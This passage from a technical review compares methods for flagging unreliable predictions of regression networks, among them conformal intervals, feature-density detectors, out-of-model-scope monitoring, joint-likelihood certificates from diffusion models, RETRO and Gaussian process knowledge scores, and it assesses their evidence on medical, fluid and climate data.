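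Conformal prediction had the lowest coverage on the heart images, at 60%. Its interval extends a fixed distance, about 24 millilitres, on either side of each prediction, so coverage is the share of predictions with errors no larger than that. The share with larger errors rose from 10% on the validation images to 40% on the test images. On the cell nuclei, however, conformal prediction had the highest coverage, at 84%, while the Gaussian ensemble had only 55%. A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect therefore can't pick a safe method in advance.

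### Rejecting images by their features

Before a network makes its prediction, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, 512 in this study. Training tends to preserve information that helps predict the output, so distances between images' features are less sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as a brighter sky. But the features depend on the training outputs, so a detector that uses them is not a novelty detector in the strict sense.

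The team's main detector fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of the training images. The mixture is a weighted sum of four bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre and shape. An image counts as novel if its features have a low density under this mixture. A second detector uses the average distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space. The team set both thresholds at the 95th percentile of the validation scores, so each detector rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

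The table shows results for Gaussian networks with the mixture detector. A "miss" is an interval that doesn't contain the true value. The last column is calculated from the unrounded values of the other three, and is approximate because each figure is an average over five networks. If images were rejected at random, the share of misses caught would equal the share of images rejected.

| Data set | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Images rejected | Misses caught |
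|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 90% | 91% | 5% | 7% |
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 46% | 87% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% | 51% | 84% |
| Asset wealth | 84% | 85% | 6% | 10% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 29% | 35% |
| Brain tumour | 87% | 88% | 3% | 10% |
| Skin lesion | 80% | 82% | 15% | 25% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 9% | 11% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 35% | 49% |

The detector worked almost ideally on Cells-Tails. It rejected 46% of the test images, and about half of them have counts outside the training range if the cell counts are spread evenly. About 86% of the rejected images had intervals that missed the true count, so few rejections were false alarms.

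On the heart images, the detector rejected 29% of the 1,276 test predictions, which raised coverage by two percentage points. About 32% of the rejected intervals missed the true volume, but so did 25% of the accepted ones (roughly 220 of about 900), two and a half times the intended 10%. With Gaussian ensembles, rejecting 35% of the images raised coverage only from 79.6% to 79.8%.

Gustafsson and colleagues say it is unclear why the detector worked so much better on synthetic images than on real ones, but they suggest that real images may need a better density model. The two detectors disagreed about the same features, which gives this some support. The nearest-neighbour detector rejected only 9% of the heart images, but it also barely improved coverage. Changing the number of clouds or neighbours barely improved coverage either.

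Another possible explanation is that the images themselves were familiar and the correct answers had changed. For an image x and a true value y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y).

The best prediction for an image therefore depends on how common each value is, unless the image alone determines the value. Suppose an ultrasound frame fits volumes of 50 and 80 millilitres equally well. If the smaller volume is four times as common in training, the best prediction is 56 millilitres. If the larger is four times as common among the test images, the best prediction for the same frame is 74. A network trained on contracted hearts would be 18 millilitres too low on average for such frames, and no score based on the image could detect this error.

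A synthetic image of cells leaves much less doubt about the count, so the shift in counts matters mainly because it produces crowded or sparse images that the network hasn't seen. The interval widths fit this explanation. On validation images, they averaged 15 cells for Cells-Tails, where counts ran from 50 to 150. For the heart, they averaged 52 millilitres, more than the ventricle's whole volume in the paper's example training image. The team didn't test this explanation, and it may not apply to every data set.

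On the synthetic images, rejecting inputs by uncertainty worked less well than rejecting them by density. On Cells-Gap, rejecting images for which a Gaussian network predicted a high variance removed only 3% of them and left coverage at 65%. Rejecting images on which the ensemble's predictions disagreed removed 9% and left coverage at 68%. About half the images had cell counts that none of the networks had trained on, yet the networks' predictions for them mostly agreed. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, a concern Valentin also raised about landing aircraft.

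These results come from one fairly small type of network, and a larger one might produce better features. Coverage also doesn't measure how far the true values fall outside the prediction intervals that miss them.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Every asset-wealth test image came from a country that was absent from the training data, yet the detector accepted 94% of them. If the detector is meant to recognise new countries, it clearly failed. But 85% of the intervals for the accepted images were correct, so rejecting all the images would have discarded far more correct intervals than wrong ones.

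Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should judge such cases by whether the model's predictions are correct. They define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs outside that scope. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. Scope depends on the model, so a better network needs a different monitor even if its training data are the same.

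They also consider "out of distribution" too vague as a target. In one example, they brighten photographs in steps. After two steps, the network's accuracy has fallen by about 13 percentage points, but it still classifies more than 80% of the images correctly. Anyone with the labels can count the errors, but there is no obvious point at which the photographs leave the distribution.

Their experiments combined each of three collections of small photographs with nine sets of foreign images: three with new kinds of object, three with altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three with deliberate attacks on the network. Running each combination on two types of network made 54 tests.

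First, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of each image. Even with new kinds of object, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the networks also misclassified some ordinary images. It caught a smaller share with altered images and attacks, and the networks had classified many of the rejected images correctly.

Six real monitors ranked differently by errors caught than by foreign images caught. One monitor, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the usual test of catching foreign images. A developer who chose a monitor by that test could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

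They also tried leaving out the few training images that the network gets wrong, which monitors usually include when learning what is normal. This tightened the boxes and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were correct. Askenazi and colleagues took the same idea much further by drawing their hull around accurately predicted materials.

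All of this evidence comes from classification, and Guérin and colleagues say only that the argument extends easily to other tasks. In regression, defining the scope requires an error tolerance, and a perfect monitor is then the ideal rejector that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. Because of noise, a real monitor can at best rank inputs by their expected error.

False alarms are probably a bigger problem in regression than in classification. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must be wrong about a frog, so rejecting a new kind of object is never a mistake. In most regression tasks, a new kind of input still has a correct answer, and the network may predict it. For example, a heart has a volume whatever its condition.

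The heart data illustrate this. Suppose a clinic's network receives 1,000 images like those in training, for which its intervals miss the true value 10% of the time, and 100 images of filled hearts, for which they miss 27% of the time. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject only the 100 filled hearts. It would catch 27 of the 127 misses, or 21%, and 73 of its 100 rejections would be false alarms. The objection therefore also applies to regression, and it becomes stronger when unfamiliar images are rare.

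### Do the detectors recognise a different distribution?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025, a different Li from the one in the materials research) raise a separate objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept the goal of recognising inputs from a different distribution, but argue that common detectors measure something else. Some measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and others measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose.

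A network keeps the features that help with its own task, and these may not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. To find the limit for any detector that uses a network's features, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not be trained this way. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on their hardest set of unfamiliar images.

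Developers also have to choose which features a detector compares. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But those directions depended on the foreign images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know which foreign images the model will receive therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

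This part of the objection should apply at least as strongly to regression, because a network that predicts one number may need very few features. For example, a network that counts cells could rely largely on an image's total brightness. It would then return a confident count for a photograph of stars, and its features would look ordinary.

The argument about uncertainty needs more adjustment for regression. In a classifier, uncertainty usually means that several labels are plausible. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty was high for familiar photographs showing more than one kind of object, and as low for some foreign textures as for ordinary photographs. Low uncertainty on foreign inputs clearly occurs in regression too, as the agreement between networks on Cells-Gap shows. High uncertainty on familiar inputs is a fault only if the aim is to recognise foreign images. A familiar input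 that is hard to predict is likely to have a large error, so a monitor meant to catch errors should flag it.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even if unfamiliar inputs remain just as different from the training data. In the earlier linear regression example with five compounds at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a new compound at 7 had a leverage of 1.8. With 100 compounds at each of those values, its leverage falls to 0.018. The estimated uncertainty from limited data almost disappears at 7, although no training compound lies beyond 5.

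That certainty is justified only if the relation stays linear after 5. More flexible models can behave differently. In the earlier model with separate bins, predictions for an empty bin stay uncertain no matter how many points fall into the others. So whether this part of the objection applies to a regression model depends on how strongly data in one region affect its predictions in another.

Density estimates have another limitation, unrelated to labels, which is that they aren't the best detector for any particular kind of foreign input. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and foreign ones a bell curve with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 0.86. A rule that treats larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, although it describes the familiar data far less well. If the foreign inputs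 had a mean of −2 instead, that rule would score 0.08, while density would still score 0.86. Density is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where foreign inputs will lie.

Density also depends on how an object is measured. If the widths of square objects are spread evenly between 0 and 10, widths of 1 and 10 are equally typical. If a technician records area instead, the density at an area of 1 is ten times that at an area of 100, so the larger object now looks more novel even though neither object has changed.

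The two objections can lead to opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues would consider it a failure of detection to accept images from unseen African countries, though they also say that many users need models that cope with mild shifts more than they need warnings about them. Guérin and colleagues would consider it right to accept those images whenever the predictions are right. Their standard is the better one for deciding whether to trust a predicted number. The work by Li's team is still useful for that purpose because it explains how a detector can miss an unfamiliar input that does cause an error.

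### Errors that nobody has collected

A serious objection to judging monitors only by errors is that developers can count errors only on inputs with known true values, which come from conditions someone has already encountered and measured. Developers can't sample errors on truly new inputs in advance. A monitor tuned to catch known errors may therefore miss the ones that matter most.

Suppose a hospital tests two monitors on images from its three scanners. The first catches 80% of the errors and the second 50%, so the hospital installs the first. When a fourth scanner arrives, the first monitor catches only 10% of the errors on its images, because it had learned the particular faults of the old machines. The second would still have caught 50%. The hospital could not have learned this from its original test, which used only images from the old scanners.

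An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how narrowly such learning can generalise. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third category for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, since they resemble cups, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that a category for unfamiliar inputs works only if its training examples represent what will come later, and give autonomous driving as a case where each surprise is different.

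In another of their experiments, training a network to be uncertain about foreign images also lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects shown in an altered form. A medical network trained this way might flag more images from a new hospital as unfamiliar and also make worse predictions there.

The reply is strongest against monitors that learn directly from errors, such as the steering detector trained on one type of attack. It is weaker against Guérin and colleagues, whose monitors learn only from ordinary training data. They use errors to evaluate the monitors and recommend including foreign images in the evaluation. But they set most thresholds at the value that best balanced caught errors against false alarms on the test itself, which no developer could do for conditions not yet seen.

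A practical compromise is to count errors under shifts that weren't used to build the monitor. The hospital could tune each monitor on two scanners, test it on the third, and repeat this for every scanner. The benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues follows the same principle, since it sets its thresholds on validation images without the shift. Such a test still covers only the shifts someone thought to include, so a detector based on inputs alone can be a useful second check if its threshold is set to flag only extreme cases.

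### Unfamiliar patients in clinical records

Many clinical models use tables of measurements instead of images. In *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, Lu and Ishwaran (2025) developed a detector that works with such data, including for survival models, which predict how long patients will live. Like Pfister and Bühlmann, they argue that an unusual value matters only if it affects the relation the model relies on.

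The outPro method starts with a random forest. Each decision tree sorts patients by rules such as "older than 60 and tumour longer than 3 cm". A separate procedure identifies the variables that matter for the outcome and gives each a weight. To score a new patient, outPro takes every rule the patient satisfies and removes the condition on one important variable at a time. It then counts how often each training patient satisfies the loosened rules.

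If a training patient appears n times in total, and a share pₛ of those appearances comes from loosening variable s, that patient's similarity to the new one is

W = n Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ).

The formula gives higher values to training patients who resemble the new patient on all the important variables. With three important variables and one rule, a training patient who appears once for each variable gets 3 × 2/3 = 2, while one who appears for only two of them gets 2 × 1/2 = 1. The novelty score is the average weighted distance from the new patient to the most similar training patients, typically 50 or more.

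This helps with the problem of irrelevant features that Li's team identified, but only for changes in variables the forest found useful. Lu and Ishwaran define their target as a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which no score can detect from a new patient's measurements alone.

They tested outPro on simulated data, 61 public regression data sets and five sets of gene measurements from cancer patients. In the real data sets, they created artificial anomalies in three ways: making individual values more extreme within their usual range, breaking the usual combinations of values, or pushing values beyond the range seen in training. On the public data sets, versions of outPro ranked first against 11 other methods at detecting unusual combinations and out-of-range values. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked first for extreme values within the usual range, where the researchers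 had used a form of that distance to decide which cases counted as anomalies. On the gene data, versions of outPro ranked first for all three kinds of anomaly.

The design favoured outPro because the researchers altered only the variables that best predicted the outcome, which are the ones outPro concentrates on. They also scored the methods by how well they found the altered cases, and did not report whether predictions for those cases were worse.

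The clinical example uses records of 6,142 patients who had surgery for adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus, with 35 variables for each. Surgeons also remove nearby lymph nodes, and Lu and Ishwaran studied how the number removed relates to novelty in patients with deeply invasive tumours and cancer in at least one node. In 31 rounds, they held out all of these patients who had at least a given number of nodes removed, from 0 to 30, and scored them for novelty against everyone else.

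The average novelty score fell as this minimum rose. It dropped below the 95th percentile of the training scores at a minimum of about three nodes removed for patients with cancer in one to six nodes, and about 30 for those with cancer in seven or more. The researchers advise removing around 30 nodes when a surgeon suspects a deeply invasive tumour, and note that earlier survival studies of the same registry support similar numbers.

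The novelty scores add little to that medical argument, because they measure how closely patients resemble the training data, not whether the operation helps. With a minimum of zero, the training data contain no patients of this type, so the held-out patients are bound to look unfamiliar. As the minimum rises, more patients with the same disease stay in the training data, which could lower the scores even if removing more nodes had no effect on survival.

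More importantly, the study doesn't report whether the forest predicted survival less accurately for patients with high scores. The registry records deaths, so this comparison looks feasible, although it would need a statistical adjustment for patients who were still alive at their last check-up. Suppose the forest predicts that 40% of a flagged group and 40% of an accepted group will survive for five years. If 39% of the accepted patients do but only 25% of the flagged ones, the flagged predictions deserve less trust. If both figures are close to 40%, the flagged patients may be unusual, but the forest still predicts their average survival well.

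## Scientific simulations: scoring the prediction together with the input

Researchers in scientific computing can often check a prediction by running a slower simulation that they trust, so they can test directly whether flagged predictions are less accurate. A hospital, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a survival prediction was right.

Physicists describe fluids, waves and heat with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. Solving these equations step by step is slow, so some researchers train a neural network on solved examples to predict a later state directly from a starting one. The network outputs a field of numbers, such as the velocity at every point of a grid, and this field can look plausible even when it is wrong.

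Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score each prediction by how likely the input and the predicted output are as a pair. For an input x and a prediction ŷ, the score is

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

The first term is high if inputs like x are common in the training data. A density-based novelty detector uses only this term. The second term is high if outputs like ŷ are common for inputs like x. The method flags the prediction if the total is low.

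Suppose that, for inputs near x, the training outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Predictions of 2 and 4 have the same input term, so an input-only score would treat them alike. But the prediction of 4 is four standard deviations from the mean, so its log-likelihood is lower by 8, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely.

The second term can also be low because the output is hard to predict. If the outputs for one input lie within about 0.05 of their mean, the density at the mean is about 8. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the density is 0.5 throughout that range, so even the best prediction gets a low score.

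Raonić and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises smoothly between −1 and 0 and oscillates rapidly between 0 and 1. They trained a small network on 5,000 points spread evenly over both halves. The network fitted the smooth half well but predicted roughly the average value throughout the oscillating half. Because inputs were equally common in both halves, the poor predictions could not be identified from input density alone. The model of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs spread its probability almost evenly over the oscillating half, which lowered the score there.

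This example also suggests a weakness, since the same joint model would still have given correct predictions a low score if a better regression network had learned the oscillations. The score depends partly on how hard the relation is for the model that estimates the likelihood, which may differ from how hard it is for the regression model.

### How a diffusion model gives a likelihood

One of the team's data sets consists of humidity maps with 128 by 128 values, so an input and its prediction together contain 32,768 numbers. Kernel density estimation is impractical with so many dimensions, so the team used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

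They joined each training input to its true output, added random noise, and trained a network to remove the noise. To do this well, the network has to learn which changes would make a noisy pair more like the training pairs. Its output therefore estimates the direction in which the density rises fastest at each noise level.

To score a new pair, the method follows a smooth path from that pair to a state that is almost pure noise. The density of pure noise has a simple formula. The method then corrects for how much the path stretched or squeezed the space around it:

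log p₀(z₀) = log p_T(z_T) − ½ ∫ σₜ² (∇·s)(zₜ, t) dt.

Here z₀ is the new pair, z_T is the end of its path, σₜ sets the amount of noise, and s is the estimated direction of rising density. The divergence ∇·s measures how much that direction spreads out or converges around a point, which determines the stretching.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the added noise widens it to 10. The path moves a point from 2 to 20, where the density under the wide curve is 0.0054. Because the path stretches the space tenfold, the density at the starting point is ten times higher, or 0.054, which is the correct value for the original curve at 2.

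With thousands of dimensions, calculating the divergence exactly would take a lot of computation, so the team estimated it with random vectors. Scoring one prediction on a single graphics card took 0.21 seconds with 32 vectors and 0.02 seconds with two, with almost identical results. Training the second network, a diffusion model, takes more computation. For one of the problems, it had 22.2 million adjustable parameters, slightly more than the regression model itself. Training it requires no access to the regression model, and users can apply it to several regression models that perform the same task.

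### A familiar flow with a bad prediction

The most informative experiment used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team trained one network on three types of starting flow and tested it on six. The table shows one randomly chosen prediction for each type.

| Starting flow | In training data | Absolute error | Log-likelihood of the pair | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
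| Brownian | No | 0.012 | 5.59 | No |
| Shear layer | Yes | 0.019 | 5.48 | No |
| Patches of constant rotation | No | 0.020 | 5.51 | No |
| Gaussian vortices | Yes | 0.037 | 5.47 | No |
| Moderate sine waves | No | 0.078 | 5.26 | Yes |
| Sine waves | Yes | 0.451 | 4.99 | Yes |

The network predicted two unfamiliar types well, and the joint score did not flag them. It did flag the sine-wave flows, which the network predicted badly even though they were in the training data. These flows are chaotic, and learning them would have taken many more examples.

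The likelihood of the input alone was highest for the sine-wave flows, the type with the largest errors. Across the whole test, a threshold on the joint likelihood correctly classified 94.7% of predictions as having large or small errors. A threshold on the input likelihood classified only 40.4% correctly, and four other input-only scores were correct for 48% to 49%. This is direct evidence that novelty can be a poor guide to error, but it comes from a test where the familiar inputs included the hardest ones.

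The choice of threshold also helped. The team usually took a sample of training cases, found the median log-likelihood, and flagged anything more than 1.5 standard deviations below it. In this experiment, they left the sine-wave flows out of that sample, so the threshold reflected only the two training types that the network predicted well. If all three training types had contributed equally and scored as in the table, the threshold would have been about 5.13, which would still have flagged the sine waves but accepted the moderate ones.

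### Results beyond one type of flow

The team tested the score on four other problems. One was the wave equation, with only 1,000 training examples and some test waves rougher or smoother than any in training. Another fluid experiment trained a network on a single type of flow.

The humidity test used MERRA-2, a record of past weather based partly on satellite observations. A network trained to predict humidity over South America 12 hours ahead was then applied to Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia. The last problem was to mark the tumour in slices of brain scans. This means classifying each pixel rather than doing regression, but the error can still be measured as a number.

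| Test | AUROC for large errors | Accepted despite a large error | Flagged despite a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.936 | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid, one training type | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fluid, three training types | 0.992 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain tumours | 0.808 | 7.7% | 18.0% |

The percentages are shares of all test predictions, and the last column is calculated from the published accuracy. In the regression tests, an error counted as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors in a small sample of training cases. The score was therefore tested against true errors, and it ranked them very well in the three fluid and humidity tests.

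Some of these tests were easier than they look. The score flagged every prediction for Africa and Asia and most of those for Australia and Oceania, but the humidity network was also less accurate in these unfamiliar regions, so an input-only detector might have done well there too. The published comparison with input-only scores covers only the mixed fluid test.

Other scores from the same diffusion model, such as how sharply the path to noise bends, did nearly as well as the likelihood when they too used the input–prediction pair. Their AUROCs averaged 0.906 to 0.927, compared with 0.945 for the likelihood. One beat the likelihood on the wave equation, and three did on humidity. Including the prediction seems to matter more than which score is used.

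The likelihood beat uncertainty estimates from dropout, the method one of the reactor studies used, which switches off random parts of a network. On the wave equation, the likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.96. Dropout reached at most 0.64, and a more elaborate version of it reached 0.82.

The brain scans gave the weakest results. The score flagged only 74% of the worst predictions, such as those that missed a tumour entirely. A stricter threshold raised this to 83%, but then 30% of all predictions were flagged despite having small errors. Raonić and colleagues chose the final setting as a compromise after comparing such results, so the trade-off could be worse on new scans.

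### Why the certificate is not a guarantee

The researchers use "certificate" for any quantity that a user can calculate without the true answer and that indicates whether the error is small. The word usually means a stronger guarantee, such as that the error is below a stated limit with a stated probability.

They motivate their score with a bound, which they describe as heuristic. Suppose a network's average loss on the training distribution is 0.0001. At most 1% of cases from that distribution can then have a loss above 0.01, because more would push the average too high. The derivation divides this limit by the likelihood of the pair, which gives

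loss ≤ 0.01 / p(x, y)

for at least 99% of cases. A further step replaces the true output y with the prediction, assuming that the likelihood doesn't change too steeply between them.

The bound correctly allows larger errors where the likelihood is low, but including the likelihood adds no protection. The derivation assumes that the likelihood, p, is at most 1, so dividing by p can only loosen a limit that already held without it. At a p of 0.1, the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The assumption can also fail, since densities can exceed 1, and the positive log-likelihoods in the fluid experiment show that the estimated ones did.

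The 99% applies only to cases drawn from the training distribution. The bound gives no probability for cases from another distribution, which are the main reason to want a certificate. The strong link between likelihood and error was found in experiments and might not hold for a new problem.

This scoring method failed in some experiments. When the team trained the diffusion model on brain scans without adding noise to the background, the highest likelihoods often went to predictions that showed no tumour where there was one. Most pixels show no tumour, so an empty prediction looked typical. Adding noise to the background remedied this, but it required knowing which pixels were background.

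A related failure occurred with a diffusion model trained on the small CIFAR photographs. It gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like its training images, and every label the classifier gave the house numbers was wrong. Randomly mixing the label values when the classifier was unsure reduced the problem, but the scores for the two kinds of image still overlapped. As with the blank wall and the autoencoder, a simple image can score well without resembling the training data.

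The scores also can't show which of two regression models is more accurate. On the wave equation, one type of network had higher likelihoods than two others but larger errors. The score still ranked each network's own predictions well, so likelihoods can be compared only between predictions by the same model.

With some true answers from the new conditions, users can go further. The team took about 64 test cases with known errors and fitted a curve of the form

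error = a exp(−b × log-likelihood) + c.

The band around the curve was wide enough to contain three quarters of those cases. For one wave, the curve predicted an error of 0.21 ± 0.02, and the actual error was 0.227. For the sine-wave flow in the table, it predicted 0.578 ± 0.022, but the actual error was 0.451. The estimate correctly indicated a very large error, but the narrow band made it look more precise than it was. The estimate also required answers from the same unfamiliar conditions, although the score was meant to work there without any.

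A guarantee would need a limit on the error, a probability that the limit holds, and a way for users to check which inputs it covers. It would also have to allow for mistakes in the estimated likelihood, which comes from a second network trained on the same data. If the training data contain a faulty measurement or the physical relation later changes, both networks may be wrong in the same way, and the input and its incorrect prediction will look ordinary together.

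### A trustworthy prediction can still be incorrect

A simpler method compares a prediction with the known outputs of similar training cases. De Bie, Lucic and Haned developed it in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) for a large retailer whose staff wanted to know when to trust sales forecasts. Their score, RETRO, uses only the training data, the new input and the prediction, so it works with any regression model that has numerical inputs.

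RETRO first removes the 10% of training cases on which the model has the largest errors, much as the materials researchers drew their hull around accurate predictions. If there are more than 15 input variables, a small network trained to predict the output compresses them to ten. RETRO then finds the new input's nearest neighbours among the remaining cases and calculates

R = −(½d₁ + ½d₂),

where d₁ is the average distance to the neighbours and d₂ is the gap between the prediction and the average of their true outputs. Suppose d₁ is 0.4 and the neighbours' outputs average 1.1. A prediction of 1.2 gets a score of −0.25, while a prediction of 3.1 gets −1.2.

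De Bie and colleagues call a prediction correct if it matches the true value, and trustworthy if it is reasonable in light of the training data, which can be judged without the true value. A model that correctly continues a trend can make an untrustworthy prediction. Suppose the neighbours have inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and outputs of 1, 2 and 3. If the model correctly predicts 5 for an input of 5, the score penalises the prediction because the input is far from the neighbours and the output differs from the neighbours' average.

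They tested whether the two properties go together by comparing RETRO scores with the true absolute error in 117 settings, which combined 13 data sets with nine models. The models were either tested on shifted data, fitted too closely to the training data, or too simple for the task. The correlation was negative in every setting, as expected if low scores indicate large errors, and averaged −0.56.

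The correlations ranged from almost zero to almost −1. The researchers created most of the shifts by adding large amounts to important input variables, which pushes inputs far outside their usual range and can make a linear model's predictions very inaccurate. Three data sets had natural shifts, such as training on white wines and testing on red. Their average correlation was −0.47, compared with −0.53 for the artificial shifts, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the artificial ones.

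RETRO worked less well for decision trees and random forests, with average correlations between −0.39 and −0.47. These models build their predictions from training outputs, so the predictions rarely differ much from the neighbours' outputs, and the score depends mainly on distance. Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the neighbours' average output, so the difference between the prediction and that average would nearly vanish, and RETRO would be close to an ordinary novelty score.

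The team also showed 41 data scientists and analysts plots of new cases beside their neighbours. In one example, a new store was much larger than any similar store, so a user could infer that its true sales were probably higher than predicted. When asked which of two plots showed the more trustworthy prediction, between 93% and 98% chose the one RETRO had scored higher. Because RETRO's own score determined the right answer, this shows that people can read the plots but doesn't show that they can find errors.

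Sixty-three percent of participants wrongly agreed that the plot showed how accurate the prediction was. The researchers warn that a trustworthy prediction may still be wrong. The result suggests that users can easily confuse trustworthiness with accuracy, even shortly after an introduction to the method.

### Estimating the chance of a large error

Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, start from the error itself. Given a tolerance ε, they want to flag an input if

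P(error > ε | x) > γ,

where γ is the highest acceptable risk. If the probability were known exactly, no other detector could catch more errors at the same rate of false alarms.

The method has to estimate this probability, so it needs training outputs and a second model of how the output varies at each input. Suppose the regression model predicts 50, the tolerance is 5, and the second model estimates that the true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 3. The chance that the true value is below 45 or above 55 is about 17%, so the system flags the prediction if γ is 10%.

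Such estimates are often inaccurate, so the proposed detectors use a learned function to try to compensate. They draw pairs of possible errors from the estimated distribution, apply the function to each pair, and average the results. Training on cases with known errors adjusts the function so that the average is as high as possible for bad predictions and as low as possible for good ones. With a fixed function that is 1 when both errors exceed the tolerance and 0 otherwise, the average would be the square of the probability above, which ranks inputs in the same order as the probability itself.

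Altieri and colleagues tested this on eight public data sets with true errors and three tolerances for each. With absolute error, the best version's AUROC ranged from about 0.72 to 0.97. It was up to 0.034 higher than the best simpler estimate's, but no higher on one data set.

On data from a naval engine, 1.4% of predictions exceeded the error tolerance. A detector set to catch 90% of these bad predictions also flagged 9% of the good ones. Among 1,000 predictions, it would catch about 13 bad ones and raise about 89 false alarms. On data from a power plant, where 9.2% of predictions were bad, catching 90% of them meant flagging 67% of the good ones. The detector would then withhold almost 700 of 1,000 predictions.

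The training and test cases came from random splits of the same data, so the experiments didn't include a deliberate shift. The results show that the method can find errors among familiar inputs, where a novelty detector has little to flag, but they don't show whether the estimated probabilities stay useful when the inputs change.

The researchers also note that a prediction interval's coverage doesn't solve their problem. Coverage can be right on average without showing which inputs have unreliable intervals, as in Valentin's example of landing at dusk.

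### How much the data contributed

Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, ask how far a prediction rests on data rather than on prior assumptions. They use Gaussian process regression, which starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and narrows it as data arrive. A kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be related. If V₀ is the variance of the function's value at an input before any data arrive, and V₁ is the variance afterwards, the knowledge score is

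G = (V₀ − V₁) / V₀.

A score of 0 means the data made no difference, and a score near 1 means they removed almost all the initial uncertainty. In the earlier model with separate bins, where the initial variance was 100, an empty bin scores 0, a bin with one training point scores 0.99, and a bin with ten scores 0.999. Like density, the score mainly distinguishes places with almost no data from the rest.

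The fixed scale helps because users don't need to decide how wide an interval is too wide in each problem's units. But V₁ depends on the training inputs, the noise level and the kernel. The training outputs affect it only when they help to set the kernel and noise level. The score is therefore close to novelty detection with a learned measure of distance, and it can't show that a model fits badly in a region full of data.

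The kernel can also make distant inputs count as familiar. With a kernel that repeats every day, data from noon yesterday inform a prediction for noon tomorrow. If the daily pattern changes, perhaps on a public holiday, the score stays high.

Butler and colleagues give three illustrations. In a simulated test with 50 training points and 1,000 test points, leaving out inputs with low scores made abnormal outputs easier to recognise. This test used the true labels of the abnormal points, not the size of prediction errors. In a forecast of average electricity use for 370 households, the score fell over several days as the forecast moved further from the training data and visibly worsened. In a recording of a fetus's heart rate, from which the team had removed some readings so that the true values were known, the score fell further across long gaps than short ones. They leave for future work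 a systematic study of how scores relate to performance.

### Making unfamiliar inputs leave a trace

The joint likelihood requires a second network. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) instead build an extrapolation score into the network that makes the prediction. Their method applies to flow matching, in which a network gradually moves random noise to a predicted output, with the input guiding the direction and speed of the movement.

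Some failures look like ordinary predictions. For example, when the weather model FourCastNet is trained without the stronger tropical cyclones, it predicts mild conditions as an unfamiliar Category 5 storm approaches. An ordinary flow model has the same problem because the paths it learns are smooth. If a valid input produces a nearly straight path, a slightly invalid input will too.

The method changes the training to break this pattern. It creates an altered version of each valid input and adds two penalties that push the altered input's path away from the efficient speed and direction. The penalties stop once the difference reaches a set margin, which limits how much they distort the model. At prediction time, the score measures how far the path strays from a straight line travelled at constant speed. A path from 0 to 4 that passes 1, 2 and 3 at equal intervals scores 0. A path that passes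 3, 5 and 4 at those same times deviates by an average of 2 over the three points.

The method needs examples of invalid inputs during training. When no natural examples exist, it searches for small changes to valid inputs that disturb the path most. This avoids collecting unfamiliar data but requires choosing how large the changes may be. If the limit is too large, some altered inputs may be valid ones that the model should handle. Tsakonas and colleagues prove that a path with enough wasted motion must bend by at least a certain amount, but they don't prove that every unfamiliar input produces such a path.

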